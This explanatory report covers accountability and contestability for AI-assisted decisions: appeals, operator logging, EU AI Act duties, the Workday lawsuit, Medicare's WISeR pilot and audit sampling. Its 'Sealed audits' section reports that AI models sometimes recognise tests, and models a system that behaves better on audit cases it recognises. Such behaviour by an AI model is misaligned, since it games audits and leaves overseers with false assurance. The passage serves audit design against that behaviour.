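# Operators, auditors and adjudicators: who answers for decisions made with AI, and what it takes to contest one

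## Accountability, contestability and the three roles

In a human-AI deployment, people and an AI system share the work of making or carrying out decisions. Banks use such deployments to decide on loans, employers to screen job applications and schools to look for cheating. Governments use them too. The French family benefits agency, the CAF, uses a statistical model to estimate which of some 13 million households are likely to be committing welfare fraud, and about 100,000 of them face a detailed investigation each year. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, described this system to 14 experts in AI regulation and asked what they would advise a recipient flagged by it. One replied that the recipient "doesn't stand a chance", because the model's indicators count against people like her and she can do little to change them.

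Accountability concerns who has to answer for a decision made with AI. A decision is contestable if the affected person, meaning the person or business that bears the consequence, can challenge it and get it changed.

In an invented example, a benefits office's AI system flags 2,000 people as overpaid in one month. A caseworker confirms every flag, and each person's payment of 800 a month stops. The office is right about 1,600 of these people and wrong about 400. Some of them appeal.

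| Invented figures for one month | Flags | Appeals | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag was wrong | 400 | 120 | 96 |
| Flag was right | 1,600 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 104 |

The overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that change, is 104 out of 200, or 52 per cent. It covers only the people who appealed. Of the 400 people who wrongly lost money, 280 never challenged the decision and 24 challenged it and lost, so 304 wrong decisions still stand after the appeals.

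### Accountability as a relation

The word accountability often means little more than good conduct in office. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, defined it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens did not count transparency alone as accountability. When an office publishes its error figures on a website, nobody in particular has to read them or ask about them. Consequences have to be possible, though the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen and national audit offices, for example, can expose a failure but usually cannot enforce a correction. They rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the agency.

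When an AI system contributes to a decision, it is less obvious who the actor is. In the invented office, the provider, the company that built the system, chose how to train it. A manager set the score above which it raises a flag, and a caseworker clicked to confirm. Bovens called this the problem of many hands and noted that courts and administrative bodies often get around it by holding the whole organisation to account and leaving it to assign blame internally. That approach makes the office answerable for the flag, whoever or whatever produced it, which suits AI well because nobody can fine or dismiss a model.

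This definition leaves out the affected person. A parliament could summon the head of the office and force a resignation, and 400 people would still be short of 800 a month. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "Accountability without a remedy is description," where a remedy is whatever puts a wrong decision right. Conversely, an office could restore the money of everyone who complains and never explain itself to anybody. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, capture the difference by separating a duty that binds an agency from a right that a person can invoke. Their example is North Carolina, whose framework for responsible use directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but states that it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who receives no notice cannot invoke a right to it.

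### Operator, auditor, adjudicator

The operator, which European Union law calls the deployer, is the organisation that runs the system in use. It does the monitoring, which means watching and recording what the system does, and the settlement, which means putting decisions into effect, here by stopping a payment. The operator is the actor in Bovens's relation and is best placed to explain what happened: which data went in, what score came out, who confirmed the flag and when the money stopped.

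An auditor checks whether a deployed system keeps to its governance constraints, such as an error limit, a ban on some use or a duty of human review, and reports the findings without deciding any individual case. When someone challenges a particular decision, an adjudicator judges whether it was right and decides whether it stands. Bovens put courts and auditors in separate classes of forum, and warned that forums with different criteria are likely to judge the same conduct differently.

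Such verdicts can differ without either being mistaken. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes a system that estimates a probability from a person's data and acts when the estimate exceeds a threshold. A decision is "normatively" wrong if it misjudges the fact, for instance because the claimant never received too much. It is "epistemically" wrong if it departs from what her true data would warrant at the chosen threshold. Suppose the invented office's estimates are perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 80 per cent of people with a score of 0.8 did receive too much, and the 2,000 flagged people have an average score of 0.8. The office should then expect 400 wrong flags. An auditor who checks the system against a limit of one wrong flag in five would pass it, while an adjudicator who knew the facts would rule in favour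 of each of the 400 people wrongly flagged.

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) uses "adjudicator" differently. It has a parallel scheme of evidence producers, verifiers and adjudicators, borrowed from financial audit, but its adjudicators are boards or governance committees that set decision thresholds and resolve conflicts between certifications, and nobody in the scheme hears the claimant.

### What contestability is, and what it is not

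Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. It is easy to confuse with explanation. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She may understand the decision and still have no way to verify the score or produce evidence against it. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, make the same distinction between understanding a decision (explainability) and acting on it (contestability).

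Recourse, by contrast, means changing one's own situation to get a better result next time, and as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, it assumes that the decision was correct. A flagged claimant might be advised to work fewer hours so that her income falls below the limit, which is no help if her income was already below it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse assumes a cooperative relationship, whereas a person who contests a decision faces an institution that may prefer its error to stay hidden.

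An audit examines decisions in aggregate and can leave all of them unchanged. Human oversight lets a member of the operator's staff monitor the system and intervene, but the caseworker who confirmed 2,000 flags heard from none of the people concerned. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) follows the legal scholar Sarra in arguing that a human in the loop is not enough if that human and the affected person cannot exchange arguments about the case.

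Scholars disagree about how broadly to define contestability. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a past decision be revoked. The power to contest belongs to the individual, a layperson who may have expert help. They develop the definition for fully automated decisions and exclude those that also involve a human decision-maker, who may misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one. Alfrink and colleagues define contestability broadly, as AI systems being open to human intervention throughout their life, including design, with means for both affected people and third parties to scrutinise them. Moreira and colleagues also use a broad definition, which includes influence over a system's future decisions.

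Huang and Grote object that the broad definition includes a separate question, whether anyone should be using the system at all. Answering that question requires different information, and developers and operators bear the burden of proof, whereas a claimant contesting her own case has to find the error herself. Their objection seems right as far as it goes, but some of the experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed observed that a single decision may offer nothing to challenge when an office has followed all its rules, and that only the pattern of decisions exposes a bad policy. If the invented office's threshold produces 400 wrong flags a month, successful appeals will not lower next month's figure. Someone has to dispute the threshold itself, and that falls to claimants acting together, civil society organisations or regulators, who can see many cases at once. The narrow and broad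 powers therefore belong to different parties, and an office can grant one without granting the other.

### From flag to appeal

In this invented example, one of the 400 is a woman whose employer filed the same month's wage twice. The duplicate doubles her recorded income, so the system raises a flag, and the office's logs record the data and the score. A caseworker confirms the flag, which makes the decision the office's own. After settlement, she does not receive the 800 she expected.

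A claimant's options depend a good deal on the letter she gets. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets out a procedure that Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2021: a notice of the decision, a notice that the person may contest it, an explanation, a way to start the challenge, and then the review. The two notices are separate because a claimant can learn that her payments have stopped without learning that she may object. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a 2024 workshop about AI in American government, treats notice that the recipient can understand and act on as a prerequisite of contestability. The operator has to provide all of this, although its own decision is being challenged.

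She appeals within the challenge window, the period for disputing the decision, and encloses her payslips. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and their definition requires only enough to trigger a review. A payslip that differs from the office's figure should be enough for that. To overturn the decision, she may need a note from her employer saying that she does not hold a second job at the same wage.

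The office, as the operator, first reconsiders its own decision, which is called internal review. If it upholds the decision, she can go to an outside adjudicator, such as a tribunal, which obtains the office's records, compares them with her payslips and makes a ruling. If she wins, the operator has to restart the payment and make up the missing months. An auditor sampling flags at the same time could find that one in five is wrong, and might even trace some of the errors to duplicate wage filings, but cannot order anyone to pay her.

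### Five ways a challenge fails

Her appeal could have broken down at several points along this route. Stewart, who also studied 168 legal cases, sorts the breakdowns into five types.

| What is missing | In the invented office | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The letter announces the stop and gives no cause | A duty to explain |
| Evidence | The letter cites excess income, but she cannot see or test the figures | Access to the data and a way to test the decision |
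| Forum | She can see the doubled wage and has nowhere to send her payslips | A compulsory appeal route |
| Standards | A reviewer reads the payslips with no rule on what would prove her case | Published criteria and precedents |
| Remedy | The office admits the error and the payment stays stopped | A duty to correct |

In Stewart's view, most research and regulation deals with missing reasons and neglects the rest. Stewart presents the stages as a pipeline in which each requires the one before, though the order looks looser than that. The claimant knows her own wage, and a tribunal that can demand the office's records may find the double entry even if the letter gave no reason. But without a forum or a remedy, her challenge fails however good her documents are. Some of the 280 people who never appealed may have given up at the stage in the table's first row, which appeal statistics would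 not show.

### An appeal form answered by the same model

Suppose the hypothetical office replaces its review desk with an online form and uses the model that raised the flags to answer every appeal. Formally this is still internal review, since the operator is reconsidering its own decision. But it fails as accountability because no one receiving the appeals can question the office or impose consequences on it.

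Whether the decision is contestable depends on what evidence the form accepts. The woman with the doubled wage can correct her income figure, and when the model scores her again, the flag disappears. Freiesleben and colleagues count incorrect data about a person among the kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision, and the form works for that kind. A second invented claimant might have an accurate record that includes a lump sum of back pay, which the benefit rules disregard. The model has no field for back pay, so it would reach the same result however many times she appealed. (A generative model might vary between runs, but a reversal by chance would not correct the omission.) Freiesleben and colleagues would also accept neglected evidence of this sort, as well as proof that equally good models disagree about her, but the form accepts neither, so she cannot use it to contest the decision.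 The Lawfare workshop recommended a right that closely fits her situation, which would let her present the reviewer with legally relevant facts that the automated process leaves out.

Meta faces a similar dispute. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that Meta flagged for deletion the accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. She appealed, and a week later received a refusal that read in part, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 users have signed a petition that asks, among other things, for human review of appeals. Yet Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that people make the final decision on appeals against account disablement. A user who has only the refusal cannot tell whether a person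 decided her appeal. Meta's spokesman replied that its older tools had banned the accounts the Times raised, and that its new ones make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff. That error rate is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show whether the decision about Hanson was right.

Having a different model handle appeals may help less than one would hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested large language models on 84 grading judgements that another AI model had got confidently wrong. They gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96 per cent, against about 50 per cent expected from their usual pattern of errors. Grading is very different from deciding benefits, but the result bears on a safeguard that Alfrink and colleagues describe, in which a second automated system outside the organisation also assesses cases and a person reviews any disagreements.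 If both systems make the same error, they don't disagree, so the case does not go to a person.

Having a human reviewer doesn't settle the matter either. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a higher standard. It calls for an impartial review that is more than a formality, by someone with access to the material on which the case depends. The invented office had a human caseworker from the start, who confirmed all 2,000 flags. If the same caseworker handled the appeals and saw only the score, the woman with the back pay would lose again.

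## Operators: running the system, keeping records and carrying out decisions

A reviewer who sees only a score can do little except confirm it. Whether the reviewer sees more depends on which records the operator kept, a choice it made long before anyone objected. The operator handles each decision from configuring the system to notifying the person, and a careless early step can make a good appeal unwinnable.

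### Configuration and data

Before the invented benefits office flags anyone, someone has to choose the score that triggers a flag, the registers that supply the data and the staff who will see the result. Setting the threshold is a policy decision as much as a technical one, because a lower threshold catches more overpayments but also stops more payments that people were entitled to. If the manager who sets it records the figure, the date and the reason, claimants acting together have something definite to dispute. Without that record, nobody may know a few months later which threshold applied.

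The data can be wrong before the model runs. In the case of the woman with the doubled wage, the system took both of her employer's filings from a register of wages. Suppose the employer notices the duplicate in March, after her payment has stopped, and corrects the register. If the office's log only points to the register, a reviewer who checks it in April finds one correct wage and no explanation for the flag. A copy in the log of the figure the system received would let the reviewer see the error.

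### Monitoring and logging

Monitoring helps the operator while the system is running, and much of it uses totals. The invented office could count its flags each week and notice that they doubled after a software update. It could also track its overturn rate, which at 52 per cent ought to worry it. But totals don't help an individual claimant, who needs a record of her own case. The entries in that record take almost no effort to store at the time, and often nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

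| Entry in the log | Invented entry for the woman with the doubled wage | What a reviewer can establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two filings of 1,900 for one month, same employer | The income figure was double the true one |
| Output | Score 0.84, threshold 0.70 | The flag followed the office's own rule |
| Model version | Version 3.1, installed two days earlier | Whether a rerun would test the same system |
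| Human action | Caseworker opened the case at 10:02:10 and confirmed at 10:02:31 | How long the human check took |
| Settlement | Payment of 800 stopped on the first of the month | What the office owes her, and from when |

Operators can easily overlook recording which version of a model they used for a decision. Providers update their models, sometimes without the operator doing anything. If an office reruns a disputed case after an update, it learns only what the new version would do. If the system includes a language model, even the same version may answer differently on a second run, so the office also has to keep the original output.

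Without an entry for the human review, the office can truthfully report that a caseworker confirmed every flag, but nobody can check what she did to confirm them. If she had 20 seven-hour days to review 2,000 flags and did nothing else, she would have an average of 4.2 minutes for each. Timestamps would show whether she spent that long, but not what she considered.

### Settlement and notice

Before the payment stops, the woman can ask the office not to act on a mistake, but afterwards she has to get the mistake reversed while living on 800 less. The office can return the money but cannot undo a missed rent payment. When a decision releases money, the operator may be unable to get it back. A bank that approves a transfer to a fraudster, for example, may find the account empty an hour later. An operator that expects challenges can make its actions easier to reverse, for instance by marking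 a stopped benefit as provisional, so that a successful appeal restarts the payment without a new application.

The operator then has to notify the person. It should keep a copy of the letter and record the date it was sent, because the time limit for a challenge often runs from that date. If the letter is never sent, the claimant can learn of the decision only from her bank balance.

### Duties of deployers in EU law

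Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act makes several of these steps legal duties for deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems used for hiring or for granting, reducing or reclaiming public benefits. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, which may be less time than a person has to bring a challenge. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

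An office could comply with the Act and still lack most of the entries in the table. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it prescribes minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match. For a benefits system, it specifies the purposes of the logs, such as tracing risks, but not their contents. Article 26 also requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A wage register can meet that requirement and still list one woman's wage twice, because the accuracy of her record is governed by data protection law.

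Deployers must comply with Article 26 from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them.

The Act also uses the word "operator", to cover providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that builds a hiring tool and an employer that uses it are both operators under the Act, but only the employer is one in the narrower sense.

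### Where the provider's responsibility begins

The provider and the operator each control something the other does not. The provider of the invented office's model gave it no field for back pay, and the office chose to stop payments based on the model's flags. Together, these choices caused the claimant with the lump sum to lose her benefit. The AI Act requires the provider to describe the system's known limits in its instructions, and the deployer to use the system accordingly. But a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

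The United States has no comparable federal statute, so courts have to apply older law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's hiring software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, the provider, rather than the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday's defence is that its customers make the hiring decisions. Mobley alleges that the software went beyond applying employers' criteria by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, which employers traditionally do themselves. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

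In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. The agent theory does not excuse the employers, because someone who delegates a task to an agent normally remains liable for it.

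Configuration records became important in the case almost at once, when Lin ordered Workday in July 2025 to supply a list of the customers that had switched on features from HiredScore, a company it had acquired. An applicant cannot know which features an employer enabled, but her place in the lawsuit may depend on it.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In one American programme, the companies that supply the AI also do most of the operator's work. Medicare is the federal health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for treatment directly and doctors rarely have to ask first. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, announced a change for a short list of procedures in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). The change, called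 the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, began in six states on 1 January 2026 and will run for six years. For these procedures, doctors in those states can either request prior authorization, a provisional finding before treatment that Medicare will pay, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Either way, a private company does the review using AI and similar tools.

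Three bodies share the work that a single office does in the invented example. The vendor decides whether a request meets Medicare's rules. A regional claims contractor, usually a private insurer, then pays or denies the bill and handles appeals. CMS monitors the vendor. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the vendors, because the claims contractors issue the denials but must follow the vendors' findings.

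The health department had argued that WISeR changes no coverage rule and, being voluntary, alters nobody's rights. GAO answered that it was voluntary for the vendors but largely not for doctors, who face review whichever route they choose. It concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before the pilot took effect. The Senate then voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution repealing it. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that a House committee had voted on 9 June to bar its funding. That bill stalled, and the pilot continues under a stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

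### How the vendors earn their fee

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the formula for paying vendors. CMS multiplies the number of requests that never led to a paid claim by the average amount Medicare paid for such claims in the region over the previous twelve months. It then subtracts a share for denials the ordinary claims contractors would have made anyway. If they used to deny 3 per cent of claims, $1,000 of avoided spending counts as $970. The vendor receives a percentage of the result. CMS amended the formula in December 2025, and its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) still provides for a discount, a quality adjustment and the recovery of payments. The claims contractors, by contrast, receive the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

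CMS added safeguards because this formula rewards refusals. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that technology can approve a request, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. That review may not be thorough. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times, at the vendor's expense, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician. CMS audits the vendors' decisions, lowers their pay for poor quality and can expel them. If the doctor treats the patient despite the refusal and wins an appeal over the bill, the vendor loses its fee.

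That last safeguard works only if someone appeals, and only a denied claim can be appealed. A patient whose request the vendor refuses therefore has nothing to appeal until a doctor has warned her that Medicare will probably not pay, performed the procedure and billed for it. If she goes without the procedure and nobody resubmits the request successfully, she is in much the same position as the 280 people in the invented office who never challenged a wrong decision, except that the vendor keeps its fee whether or not the refusal was right.

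The quality adjustment is also a weak deterrent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot, obtained the guide to the vendors' quality scores and found that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. CMS does have stronger powers to withhold payment or end the contract.

### The first months

The vendors were supposed to answer a request within three days, or two in urgent cases. That left little time, because each request needs a tracking number to link the vendor's decision to the later claim, and the Medicare system can take 24 to 36 hours to generate one.

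About a month before the launch, the Ohio vendor Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, according to EFF's records. It proposed approving every request automatically until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available" because CMS would not delay the start.

By March, CMS had written to four of the six vendors. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters, which CMS released to EFF in October. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists each state's vendor.

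| State | Vendor | What CMS raised, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and a questionable pattern of denials |
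| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No letter among those released |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No letter among those released |

Most of these failures were in notification. A doctor who receives a blank letter, or no letter, does not know what evidence to add when she resubmits. CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed launch schedule and said the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

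About six months into the pilot, CMS also ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the turnaround time. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* described this as the agency's first acknowledgement of the pilot's failures, but letters released later show that CMS had been privately pressing vendors since February. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that the findings against Virtix concerned its operations, not the accuracy of its AI.

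The delays affected patients. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours for each spinal injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had previously taken about two weeks to complete. The state's hospital association ran the survey and a senator opposed to the pilot published it, so both had an interest in the findings, but CMS's own letters describe similar delays.

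By early November EFF had received about 1,800 pages, including contracts, weekly status reports and doctors' complaints. According to one status report, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. A refusal rate cannot show that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose these procedures on the suspicion that they were overused.

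Little is known about the AI itself. EFF also asked for any tests of the vendors' systems for accuracy, bias or invented content, and after its first release of records it still considered basic questions about those systems unanswered. The vendor in Texas, quoted in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, says its technology only automates approvals, but officials estimated that 62 per cent of requests there were approved at the first attempt. If both are right, clinicians were responsible for the requests not approved at first. To check this, an outsider would need to know what the system showed each clinician before she decided. CMS's request for applications lists approvals, refusals, processing times and reversals as metrics. It does not list the AI's recommendation, although CMS can ask for more.

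### CMS's case and the fall in treatment

CMS starts with the harm done by unnecessary procedures, which cost public money and can injure patients. Medicare has seldom checked in advance whether a procedure is needed, and GAO cites an earlier finding that fewer than 1 per cent of claims undergo manual review. *Medicare Program Integrity*, by the health policy research group KFF, puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34.0 billion in 2026, but that figure includes claims with missing paperwork and does not measure fraud. CMS also stresses that coverage rules and appeal rights stay the same, and it wants AI to approve most sound requests quickly.

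Skin substitutes, which doctors apply to chronic wounds, are the strongest example. They accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent nationally on WISeR's procedures in 2024, and their average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. But that could be an argument for changing the price, and CMS has been changing its payment rules separately.

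When the agency earlier required prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, an evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This supports prior authorization in general, but it is weaker evidence for WISeR, because ordinary claims contractors, who had no share in the savings, reviewed the ambulance requests.

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first broad measurement of WISeR's effect in the medical journal *JAMA* on 26 October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they compared the change in the six pilot states, from before the launch (2024 and 2025) to after it (January to June 2026), with the change in the rest of the country, which removes trends common to both. Epidural steroid injections for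 pain fell by 15.0 per cent, or about 110 a month in the average pilot state, and the other covered procedures fell by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not require approval, which makes the pilot the likely cause of the declines.

Both CMS and its critics can cite a fall this large, because the procedures that were not done may have been wasteful or needed. Neprash has said that the researchers cannot yet tell which. Some of the fall may also be delay, since a patient who asked in May and waited eight weeks would have had her injection after the study ended. Distinguishing reduced waste, lost care and delay would require someone to read the medical files behind the refused and delayed requests and judge each against Medicare's criteria.

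## Auditors: checking the system against its rules

Drawing a random sample of the refused Medicare requests and judging each file against the coverage criteria would be an audit. An auditor studies how a system behaves over many cases and reports a rate, such as the share of refusals that broke the rules. To calculate that rate, she needs a rule to check against, a list of cases to sample from and a way to tell whether each case followed the rule.

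In the invented benefits office, the choice of rule can decide an audit's result before it starts. If the rule allows the system to flag only people who score above 0.70, all 2,000 flags will pass, because the software applies that threshold itself. If the rule instead limits wrong flags, the auditor has to find out who was actually overpaid by contacting employers and reading payslips. That can take hours per case, while checking a score takes seconds.

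The result also depends on which list the auditor samples from. The system had wrongly flagged 120 of the 200 people who appealed, so an auditor who sampled only appeals would find an error rate of about 60 per cent, three times the rate for all flags. A list of flags also leaves out everyone the system should have flagged but did not.

### Who audits, and on what terms

Auditors differ in how much they can see, how much they depend on the organisation they check and whether they are allowed to publish what they find.

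| Kind of audit | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, by the operator's or provider's own staff | Nearly everything | Low, since the same management employs them | Usually none |
| Commissioned external audit, by a firm or nonprofit under contract | What the contract or the law provides | Partial, since the client chooses the auditor and often pays | What the contract or the law provides |
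| Regulator inspection | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand | High | Set by law, often with confidentiality limits |
| Uninvited outside research | What users, public records or court orders reveal | High | High, apart from legal risk |

In the Medicare pilot, CMS could inspect its vendors' work but did not at first publish its criticisms, while the researchers who measured the fall in treatment could publish freely but had not seen the files.

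Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators of advanced AI models often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Uninvited researchers have even less to rely on. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reviewed the policies of seven large AI companies and proposed changes that would let more outsiders test their models.

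### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor draws cases at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them. She has not shown that the system never fails, but she can rule out high failure rates. If the system failed in 1 per cent of cases, each randomly drawn case would be clean with probability 0.99, and *n* independent cases would all be clean with probability 0.99ⁿ. By convention, she rules out a failure rate at 95 per cent confidence if it would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. She therefore needs

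0.99ⁿ < 0.05, or n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which makes 299 cases. Any failure rate above 1 per cent would make a clean sample rarer still, so the same 299 cases rule out those rates as well.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The auditor can approximate the required sample size by dividing three by the failure rate. The calculation assumes that the cases are chosen at random. If the office manager picked the 299 files, it would not be valid. It also assumes that no case in the sample fails. If one does, the auditor needs 473 cases to rule out the same 1 per cent failure rate.

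Most audits of working systems find failures, and the auditor then has to report a range for the true failure rate. If she samples 100 of the invented office's flags and finds 20 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 29 per cent. The office's limit is one wrong flag in five, so she couldn't confidently pass or fail it. An office that reports only "20 per cent, within the limit" hides this uncertainty.

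### Small groups

An audit of all cases together can miss a group that the system treats badly. Suppose claimants with back pay make up 1 per cent of the flags. To rule out a 1 per cent failure rate among them, the auditor needs 299 of their cases. A random sample of all flags would need about 29,900 cases to include that many, and at 2,000 flags a month, the office would take about 15 months to produce them.

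An auditor who knows which claimants belong to the group can avoid most of this work by drawing 299 cases directly from it. In this example, the office's log does not identify these claimants, so she would have to learn from another source, perhaps an appeal, that she should look for them.

A larger audit sample can make a system more likely to pass even though it fails a small group too often. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) illustrates this with a system that is allowed to fail in at most 5 per cent of cases. It fails 2 per cent of the time for most people but 15 per cent of the time, three times the limit, for a group that makes up 1 per cent of cases. The overall failure rate is therefore 2.13 per cent. An audit of 400 cases passes the system 85 per cent of the time, and an audit of 1,600 cases passes it almost always, because a larger sample makes the auditor more certain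 that the average is within the limit. deVadoss calculates that checking the group itself, under a test that allows some failures, takes 312 of its members, or about 31,200 cases in all.

This arithmetic bears on a proposal for American courts that Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls "deference to audit". Judges would stop deferring to an agency's expertise and instead verify that it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One evaluation of a system could serve in many cases, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions, which is a real advantage for an office that decides thousands of cases a month. But if the audit covered only the average, it would give a court hearing the back-pay claimant's suit almost no evidence about people like her. The idea seems safer for disputes about the system,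 such as whether its threshold is reasonable, than for disputes about one person's payment.

### Sealed audits

These audits assume that the system treats audited cases like any others. Volkswagen broke that assumption by selling diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut emissions only while being tested. AI models sometimes show signs of suspecting that they are being tested. G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”* reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in about 13 per cent of one set of automated tests. Newer models have done so more often.

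DeVadoss proposes a sealed audit, in which nobody can tell at the time which cases the auditor will check. In the invented office, it would work as follows.

1. Before the month begins, the auditor picks 299 numbers at random from 1 to 2,000 and keeps them secret. Each number stands for a flag, in the order in which the flags will arise.
2. She publishes a commitment, a code that she computes from her list and a long random number. Nobody can work out the list from the code, and she cannot later produce a different list that fits it.
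3. The system and the caseworkers deal with the month's cases as usual.
4. Afterwards, someone independent finds out whether each chosen flag was right.
5. The auditor reveals her list and the random number, and anyone can check them against the code.

Keeping the sample secret prevents the system or a caseworker from handling its cases with special care. Because the auditor has committed to the sample, she cannot drop an embarrassing case after seeing the outcome. The failure rate in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

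DeVadoss calculated how much difference this could make for a system that should fail the audit because its true failure rate is above the 5 per cent limit. The audit covers 400 cases, and the system passes if it has 11 or fewer failures. When the system recognises an audit case, it fails 60 per cent less often than usual.

| True failure rate | Chance of a pass if the system recognises half the audit cases | Chance if it recognises all of them | Chance in a sealed audit |
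|---|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent | 8.7 per cent | 74.3 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 37.1 per cent | Almost none |
| 10 per cent | Almost none | 12.2 per cent | Almost none |

These numbers are synthetic. They follow from assumed failure and recognition rates, and deVadoss did not test any language model or working system.

Besides the statistics, the method needs someone who can judge the chosen cases afterwards without the system detecting it. An operator that controls the judging can corrupt the result, and the only remedy deVadoss offers is independent judges. Because the method uses real decisions, people may be harmed before a mistake is found. If the woman with the doubled wage were in the sample, the auditor would discover the mistake only after her payment had stopped. A sample of live cases also contains only situations that have already come up, so it is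 less useful for learning how a model would behave in a rare emergency.

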